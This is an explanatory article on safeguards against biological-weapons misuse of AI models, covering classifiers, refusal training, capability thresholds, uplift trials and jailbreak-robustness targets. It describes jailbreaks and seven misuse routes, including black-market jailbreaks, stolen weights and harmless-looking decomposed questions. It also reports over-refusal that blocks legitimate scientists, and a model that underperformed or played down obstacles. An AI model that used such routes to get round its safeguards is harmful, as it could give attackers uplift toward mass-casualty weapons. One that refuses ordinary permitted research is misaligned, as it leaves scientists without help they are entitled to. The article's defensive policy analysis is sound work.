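# Safeguards for AI models with biological capabilities: proportionality, cost and resistance to jailbreaks

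## Background: why biology needs its own safeguards

Safeguards for biologically capable AI models are measures that stop, detect or limit the use of these models to make biological weapons. The models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. Several are now good enough at biology to be of real help to a working scientist, and their developers can no longer rule out that the models would also help someone build a biological weapon. The safeguards include training the model to decline certain requests, filters that run alongside it, checks on who is using it, and review of past conversations.

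Developers treat biology separately from most other kinds of misuse partly because the worst case is so large. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, who compared the 10 or 100 people a terrorist might otherwise kill with the millions who died of COVID. The other reason is that a harmful request in biology can look very much like a useful one, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also stop many scientists.

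### What a model offers a scientist, and what it could offer an attacker

Protein design illustrates the benefit. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and designing a small protein that does this (a binder) has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company gave two of its Claude models a long written brief, internet access and computing time, then let them work on their own. The models chose which part of each target to bind, ran publicly available design programs and discarded weak candidates. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. The hit rate was about 23% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with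 a typical rate of 10 to 15%. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a large and flexible bacterial protein, produced a confirmed hit.

A second test in the same work was more routine. Claude Opus 5 received a laboratory's raw instrument files and a two-sentence request, and calculated a compound's purity within 25 minutes. Its result was within a tenth of a percentage point of the laboratory's figure. The laboratory's finished report had taken four days, though much of that was ordinary waiting.

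In both tests the models picked a method, ran the tools, caught mistakes and proposed the next experiment. Would-be attackers usually lack the skill to do this work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which draws on consultations with biosecurity specialists, says that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often gets held up at one or more steps. A patient expert adviser would help with all of these difficulties. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, but not an absolute one.

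Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results could also cause harm. It is much older than AI, and much of it is ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as this kind of research.

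In a case that became public in September 2026, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help writing a grant application, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026). The application proposed gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Grant applications are routine in science, and CBS News, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, describes the people Anthropic blocked as scientists. Checking the type of document or the users' profession would therefore not have been enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

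Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than with other available tools. A model gives a student almost no uplift by supplying a definition printed in every textbook, but it may give a great deal by coaching them through three weeks of failed experiments. To measure uplift, Anthropic ran trials that compared novices using Claude Opus 4, with its protections removed, against novices using Google or older models. Biosecurity experts graded the results. Kaplan told Perrigo that the new model's performance was "significantly greater".

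Such a result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only the harm that advanced AI adds to a world where attackers have the tools of 2023. Someone who compared the same model with whatever is freely available today would find less added harm and could reasonably argue for weaker safeguards.

The same document sets out a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, how, and what help they would need. Anthropic assumes these people would have a basic technical education and need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its safeguards therefore aim to block sustained guidance rather than single facts that anyone can look up, although they often block those too. The company concedes some uncertainty about this assumption, since a novice might get a workable plan in one short exchange and carry it out alone.

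### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a researcher working on a live vaccine asks a commercial model why her cultures keep failing. Her request passes through up to five layers of protection, which differ in what information they have and when they can act.

The account check happens before she types anything, so it relies only on her identity and location. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that some member firms screen out users in sanctioned countries. In mid-2025, the survey still classed fuller identity verification as experimental. The account check can also reduce the restrictions she faces. Under vetted access, a developer relaxes the safeguards for users whose identity, purpose and security it has checked, so some of the later filters may not apply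 to her if her institute has been vetted.

An input classifier checks the question next. A classifier is a separate program, or a reading of the model's internal state, that judges whether an exchange is harmful and can block it. The input classifier acts before the main model writes anything. Blocking is safest at this point, but judging harm is also hardest, because the classifier has only the question to go on. A question about growing a virus may well trigger it. If it does, the researcher has run into a false positive, which is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. The result varies by product. Some systems return an API-level refusal, which is a block from the provider's filters (the API is the interface through which outside software reaches the model). In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the general public in June 2026, a triggered classifier instead passes the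 question to a less capable model, which answers the user.

If the request gets through, the model can still decline it, because refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers typically give the model examples of good refusals and good answers to imitate, then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. The model works from the conversation so far and, unlike a simple filter, can shape the answer instead of only passing or blocking it. OpenAI trains its models to respond to dual-use questions from the general public with high-level explanation, which is enough to support an expert's understanding but leaves out the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. Our researcher might find such an answer not detailed enough to be useful. Refusing a request that deserves an answer is called over-refusal, whether the model or a filter does it.

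Refusal training changes how a model behaves but doesn't remove what it has learned, so the right prompt may still bring the knowledge out. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer questions its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, which limits their use to someone who needs dozens of answers. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, which is why Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards chiefly to make universal jailbreaks rare.

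Even a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. Testers measure this by comparing the answer with that of a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests. Anthropic made this comparison on eight test questions, and the helpful-only model's answers were more detailed on seven. The gap somewhat overstates how much a jailbreak degrades the model's answers, because part of it arose from testers moving on once an answer had passed.

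The output check examines the answer as the model produces it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question that the input check might miss. It can still stop the text before the user has all of it. Anthropic's input and output classifiers are themselves language models, and running them takes extra computing power for every conversation they guard.

Later review is the slowest layer, but it can draw on the most information. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use larger and more accurate classifiers, look for patterns across weeks of use, and call in human reviewers. Privacy rules and data retention limits restrict what reviewers can see, and they cannot take back an answer the user already has. They can suspend an account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. They also find jailbreaks that earlier layers missed, which the developer uses to retrain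 the classifiers. In 2025 Anthropic expected such repairs to take days to weeks.

Imperfect safeguards are worth layering because each should fail for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "uncorrelated failure modes", but they are an aim that has not been measured in any deployed system, and it may not be fully met. Anthropic, for example, trains its classifiers on examples generated from one written set of rules about permitted and prohibited uses, so a mistake in those rules could affect both the input and output checks. Account checks and human review use other information, so they are probably more independent.

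Nearly all of this protection also depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), then run and alter the model without account checks, a provider's filters or later review. Refusal training is the only safeguard that remains in the downloaded model, and further training can undo it.

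### From refusal training to layered systems

For the first years of commercial language models, the main protection against biological misuse was general refusal training, which was weak. According to Anthropic, when it first committed to better protection, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. It made that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary 2023 pledge to hold back certain models until adequate safety measures existed. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory.

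Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed under the stricter standard and the first with classifiers dedicated to biological weapons, though Perrigo notes that earlier Claude models had similar filters. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed the new protections, and that acting early let it develop and test them before they became necessary. Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic left open the possibility of extending them to chemical and other weapons later.

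In June 2025 OpenAI described similar safeguards, including refusal training, always-on monitors that block unsafe responses, automated review followed by human review, and account suspension. It had already put early versions of these into models such as o3, which it judged to be below its threshold for high biological capability. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that every member firm's published safety framework included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some included custom-trained classifiers like those that guarded Claude Opus 4. The frameworks did not specify which techniques suited biological risks or how to apply them.

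The models then improved faster than the filters' precision did. By August 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. It had launched the model two months earlier with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many false positives so that it could release the model at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions on average triggered any of the model's safeguards, but that average covers every subject, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists triggered them. The August update cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday health and teaching questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the general public could not use Fable 5 for the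 sort of protein design that Anthropic was advertising that month.

Anthropic's usual approach in late 2026 is to release one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable 5's blocked biology questions went to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that Anthropic still treats as capable of helping with known types of weapons. Passing a question to Opus 5 therefore reduces the help available without removing it, so the weaker model needs its own safeguards.

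Anyone who builds or has to judge such a system faces three questions. The first is how much protection the risk justifies. Anthropic itself concedes that nobody can yet quantify that risk from solid real-world statistics. The second is what burden the protection imposes, above all on the vaccine researcher and her colleagues, whose questions most resemble an attacker's. The third is whether the protection withstands people trying to defeat it.

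## Deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards

AI companies decide how much protection a model needs by setting capability thresholds in advance and testing each new model against them. In biology, these thresholds have been much harder to apply than to write. Developers can no longer rule out that their best models cross the lower thresholds, but they haven't shown that the models do, and most decisions so far have been based on that uncertainty.

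### The thresholds and the models near them

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

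Anthropic revised the CB-2 wording on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". An earlier version, from March 2025, covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz accepts that models replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

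The difference mattered within weeks, when Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. A model can do that without replacing a world-class specialist, so Mythos 5 could fall below the revised threshold. It is more doubtful that it would have fallen below a threshold based on uplift. Anthropic restricted the model's help with dual-use biology anyway, and did the same for Mythos 5.1 in September.

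Anthropic treats its recent top models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether they do. It puts both Mythos 5.1 and November's Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, it cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor calibration on technical points, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the High level in its Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's June 2025 wording, a High model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful assistance in creating biological or chemical threats. A higher level, Critical, covers models that could help experts create dangerous new threats. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company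 has since released far more capable models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would be surprising if its current flagship fell below the High threshold.

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds to make this decision. The higher one is a critical capability level, defined in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the level for biology if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The lower one is an alert threshold, a test result that a model is expected to reach before it becomes dangerous. Reaching it prompts closer study and, if needed, early safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025. That November, Google DeepMind found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. Both results are too old to show whether Gemini 4, its current model, has reached either threshold.

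These definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which no test score defines. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put the model above it.

### Benchmarks and expert judgment

The cheapest evidence comes from knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, ran it on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken it. This is a demanding comparison because the experts answered questions within their own specialty,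 as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of work with human pathogens. On a fourth test, which covers very rare knowledge, only one expert did better, and that expert had answered just two questions.

Scores like these show that a model can answer many of the questions a specialist would otherwise ask a colleague. They don't measure whether a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out a right one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this by giving benchmark questions to novices. Those with a model were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But they did worse than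 the models did alone, so they didn't get everything they could have from the models.

Another weakness of benchmarks is that models now pass most of them. Anthropic (2026) said, when explaining a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. These quick tests could not support a strong argument that the risk was high either, a situation the company called a "zone of ambiguity".

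Refusals can distort the scores as well. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human-pathogen questions. It did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, but those results may not be typical. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks in a protein-design test that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. To find out what a model can do, a developer has to test a helpful-only version, and even that may not be enough. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed.

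Expert red-teaming reveals abilities that a fixed list of questions will miss. To measure capability, experts work with the unprotected model and judge how much it adds, whereas red-teaming usually means trying to defeat a system's safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defense to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (crucial insights that few experts could provide), and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

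In their comments, the reviewers said that Mythos 5.1 offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten, others were guesses, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Its plans improved when users knew enough to object, but other users carried the errors forward. The model may therefore be less useful to a novice than its benchmark scores suggest, though Anthropic says some of these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the finished model.

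With so few reviewers, one person's opinion can change the overall result, as the chemistry scores show. The ratings also depend on each expert's guess about how far an attacker would have got without the model. SecureBio's own experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5. In one case, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. The experts thought the model probably was less useful to novices because it gave high-level direction without practical detail. They thought it might still help experienced attackers, a risk that a threshold based on help to novices could miss.

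Anthropic's tabletop exercises address the question behind CB-2 more directly, though they use a defensive problem. In the one for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Every team had the model, so the exercise shows how close generalists came to specialists when both used it, but not how either would have done without it.

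For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody did the work unaided to check the estimate. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that such exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Trials that compare people with and without a model

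A controlled trial uses a comparison group instead of relying on those guesses. The cheaper kind is a planning trial, in which participants only write. In Anthropic's planning trial of its Claude 4 models, novices with and without the models had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans using a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Participants with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

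Earlier planning trials found much smaller effects. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found no significant difference between plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone. Participants used models with safeguards in place and sometimes ran into refusals. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 used a research version with fewer refusals and tested 50 experts with PhDs and 50 students. It also found no significant gain, although accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The larger effect found with Claude 4 is probably due more to better models than to a better test.

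Planning trials have since gone back to testing experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. That is a large gain for people who already know the subject, though graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

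Anthropic notes that trials that only test written plans leave out access to materials, an attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye when a reaction has finished. Only a laboratory trial can test tacit knowledge. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift, but the internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help.

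*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. Both groups could use the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure.

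The group with access to models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access to a model could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

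The trial was too small to settle the main question. When only about one person in twenty finishes, the result depends on a handful of successes. If a model doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their result counts against the idea that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, but it can't exclude an increase large enough to matter if many people tried.

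The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic sees this as a general problem, since laboratory studies take so long that stronger models come out before the studies finish. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested experts, though the planning trials suggest that experts may gain at least as much as novices.

### Acting when a threshold "cannot be ruled out"

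Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before most of this evidence existed. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary protection, but it had improved on tasks related to weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to put stronger safeguards on its next and most advanced model whether or not testing had shown that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved more modestly and kept the ordinary protection.

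Under the rule Anthropic followed, a model gets the stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that it doesn't need them. A rule that required proof of danger would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards while studies continued. Sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether the much stronger Mythos 5.1 crossed the equivalent threshold.

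Developers have reason to add safeguards early because they can't undo a biological attack, and one using a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its first target. OpenAI argues that waiting for such an event before deciding how much protection is enough would be unacceptable. If the best studies always describe last year's models, a developer that waits for them will always decide too late. Developers also need practice running safeguards, which is partly why both companies introduced theirs early.

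This precautionary reasoning has no natural stopping point. Nobody can rule out that a capable model would help an attacker, so a developer could use it to justify almost any restriction indefinitely. Precaution also persuades other people less than proof would, and Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty has made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. The fairly narrow scope of the 2025 precaution, which applied to one model and mainly to biological weapons, partly answers these objections. The argument for precaution is weaker when the restrictions cover most of biology, as they did when Claude Fable 5 launched.

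Skeptics argue that high benchmark scores greatly overstate the danger. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill and months of persistence, none of which an exam tests. The best support for this view is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices mostly failed in the laboratory even though they had models that scored very well on virology questions. Anthropic replies that the physical barriers are falling as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and standard kits and equipment become easier to buy. It also takes the strong performance of the internet-only group in its pilot as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suppose.

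Eight people doing basic procedures provide only weak evidence for that last point, and the low completion rates in the larger trial count against it. The skeptics therefore have the stronger argument about novices so far, at least for the models of mid-2025. Their case is weaker for people with laboratory skills, who already have more of what a model can't supply. It is also weaker for current models, which nobody has tested in a comparable trial. The evidence supports treating a strong benchmark score as a reason to investigate and adopt provisional safeguards, but not as a measurement of risk.

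### Safeguarding too early and too late

A developer that adds safeguards too early blocks legitimate researchers' questions and weakens the answers they get, all for protection that nobody needed. Some of these problems quickly lead to complaints, and the developer can correct them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such correction, the August update to Fable 5's filters. Other problems stay hidden, because a scientist who gives up on a project after a few refusals may never tell anyone.

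If a developer adds safeguards too late, a great many people could die, and the developer might get no warning. Someone who had spent three months getting help from the unprotected model would keep what they had learned after filters were added. The chance that any one release leads to an attack is probably very small, and Anthropic calls these scenarios low-probability. But the harm is so large and so hard to reverse that even a small chance of it can outweigh a fairly heavy burden on research. That is a reason to add safeguards before the risk is proven, but not to keep every restriction once better evidence arrives.

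Anthropic said in 2025 that it might turn the stronger protections off if it found that a model did not cross the threshold after all. To show this convincingly, a trial would need to use a current model without refusals and participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model, some of them with laboratory experience. It would also need enough participants to rule out a worrying level of uplift, since a small trial could fail to detect it. Expert red-teaming would have to support the same conclusion, preferably with reviewers from outside Anthropic, which runs most of its own evaluations.

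Removing a block from one topic requires much less evidence than removing it from a whole model. To let Fable 5 answer everyday health questions, Anthropic had to show only that such answers give an attacker little help, not that the model was harmless. Changing the threshold should require more evidence. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules when they have good evidence, but wants a much higher standard when a model that might meet the threshold is already awaiting release. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 less than three weeks before mid-June, when Mythos 5 was about to be released. To judge that change, a reader needs to know how the model would have been classified under the old wording.

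## Setting a proportionate target

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no developer can bring the risk to zero. A developer that decides to strengthen a model's safeguards therefore needs a target that specifies which attackers the safeguards should stop and how hard it should be for those attackers to get the help they need.

### From a threat model to a target

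Anthropic's policy in 2025 required measures that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of weapons. The policy's wording doesn't specify a level of robustness, so Anthropic derived one from its threat model in its May 2025 safeguards report. Attackers who need dozens of answers over weeks or months would depend on a universal jailbreak, and would benefit most from one that kept the answers detailed and correct. The main goal of Anthropic's safeguards became preventing such jailbreaks, which it calls "highly effective".

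The quality of the answers matters as much as their number. In one trial, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and a jailbreak written by an expert. The people with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though they were given an extra day because of technical problems. The groups were tiny and the trial tested only one jailbreak, so Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would reduce the quality of answers as much.

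A target built this way is limited by the quality of its threat model. Anthropic says its protection is weaker against kinds of weapon it did not focus on and against novices who need only one short exchange.

### Seven routes to misuse

The safeguards report describes seven ways an attacker might still get sustained help. Anthropic considers the first one below by far the most likely and explains why it thinks the others are improbable.

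| Route | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| The attacker uses a jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search | Most likely, and the main target of the safeguards |
| The attacker discovers a jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before the many people who hunt for jailbreaks and report or post them |
| The attacker gets a secret jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | The seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it, and the attacker would risk detection |
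| The attacker abuses vetted access, by winning approval or stealing an approved customer's credentials | Vetting, monitoring and security rules for these customers stand in the way |
| The attacker steals the model's parameters | Security controls make this very hard for most attackers |
| Someone else steals the parameters and spreads a version without safeguards | The thief would also have to distribute it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
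| The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that add up to serious help | Anthropic designed its classifiers to block this |

Public jailbreaks are the first priority because they take the least skill to use. Anthropic expected that, with classifiers in place, a highly effective public jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Over a three-month project, that figure would still leave between 9 and 18 days on which an attacker could get answers, and a patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic replies that the answers would probably be worse than an unprotected model's, and that it would consider more costly measures if jailbreaks turned up far more often than it expected. The figure is a forecast, though, and Anthropic did not promise to stay within it.

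Some of the reasons for discounting the other routes are stronger than others. Stealing a model's parameters is clearly harder than typing a phrase into a search engine. But for harmless-looking questions, Anthropic explains only what the classifiers are for, which isn't evidence that they work. Attackers who use this route also look the most like ordinary scientists. Even if each route is unlikely to be open, the combined risk can be much larger. If each of the six had a 5% chance of being open to a particular attacker, and the chances were independent, the attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one open. Anthropic gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the combined risk is small.

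According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but an article on the investment site Webull reports that it also acknowledged concern about similar gaps elsewhere. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than it would seem from the number of chats. Still, for eleven months an attacker among them would have needed a jailbreak that worked only on the model's own refusals, not on the classifiers as well.

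### How robust is robust enough?

Anthropic read the 2025 standard as requiring it to identify the most prominent and likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It set no numerical target because it saw no way to base one on real-world statistics.

Anthropic also considered two stricter readings of the policy. One would have required protection against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other would have required safeguards that worked every time against the threats Anthropic had identified. It rejected both, partly because of the policy's wording. The policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, and for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if safeguards were never expected to fail. Anthropic also argued that the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures would outweigh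 their benefits, and that such measures could draw effort away from its other safety work.

These are good reasons for rejecting perfection as a target, but a critic can point out that perfection and "significant obstacles" are not the only options. A developer could require, for instance, that a skilled tester need at least a set number of hours to find a universal jailbreak, or that public jailbreaks work on no more than a set number of days a year. Neither figure would measure the risk of an attack, but either would let an outsider check whether the developer had met its target.

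The policy's wording also partly supports the critic. One criterion requires testing to show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A significant obstacle may not achieve that result, because it can still fail to stop most people determined to get past it. Anthropic also ranks the paths mainly by likelihood, but a group able to steal a model or find its own jailbreak is probably also better at making weapons, so a less likely path could account for a large share of the expected harm.

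Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its interpretation was reasonable as a first attempt in 2025, when easily found jailbreaks were the obvious problem, but it would be a poor permanent standard because a developer could meet it without stating how much risk remained.

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied a standard much closer to the strict reading. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching Fable 5, to comply with a national security order. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models following U.S. government export ban*, the company described the jailbreak as narrow rather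 than universal, said other public models would give similar help, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic is probably right about that last point, since testers find narrow jailbreaks in nearly every model. The government's position is also understandable if officials had no accepted way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic says no agreed framework exists for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one, written mainly for cybersecurity.

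### The standard since 2026

Anthropic replaced its 2025 standard in February 2026 and has revised the new one several times. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For models at the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as robust as those of 2025, including the original classifiers. The recommendation for the industry is more demanding. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing its models. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but offers no guarantee. At CB-2, which concerns new weapons, the recommended argument must also hold for well-resourced teams. Anthropic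 itself plans to extend protections of at least the 2025 strength to a wider range of uses.

Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. The company says it met the 2025 standard alone and at "reasonable costs", but that some of the protections its earlier policy set out for more capable models might be impossible without help from others.

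The industry recommendation addresses one of the critic's objections because it describes the result that safeguards should achieve. The company's own plan doesn't address it, because the plan sets a fixed minimum based on 2025. In 2025, an attacker who spent a week finding a jailbreak would have gained access to Claude Opus 4. For the same work, an attacker would now get help from a much stronger model, so equally robust safeguards can leave more risk.

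The policy now makes proportionality more formal by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the remaining risk and explaining whether the benefits of its models justify it. The company may take into account that other developers' models pose similar risks. If this is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic kept the earlier division between public universal jailbreaks and other routes in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. According to Webull, it rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low in the August report, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

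### What "effective" and "proportionate" mean

A safeguard is effective if it makes harm by the attackers in the threat model less likely or less severe, even after they have had time to adapt to it. The share of harmful test questions that a filter blocks is useful evidence of this, but a filter that blocks nearly all of them could still do little against an attacker who has found a jailbreak that works.

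A proportionate safeguard has to pass three tests:

1. Does it reduce the risk?
2. Would a less costly measure reduce the risk as well?
3. Is the reduction worth the cost?

European courts ask much the same questions when they review a government measure that restricts people's rights. Asking them in order is useful because a measure that fails an early test can be rejected without considering the rest. A ban on the word "virus" would fail at once, since attackers could easily avoid the word and nearly everyone who used it would be harmless.

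Fable 5's launch in June 2026, with almost all biology blocked, is a harder case. The block must have reduced the help available to attackers, so it passed the first test. Whether it passed the second depends on what else Anthropic could have done at the time. If the company was right that its narrower August filter gave attackers little extra help, the original block was no longer proportionate once that filter existed, even if the danger had not changed. The block may well have been proportionate in June.

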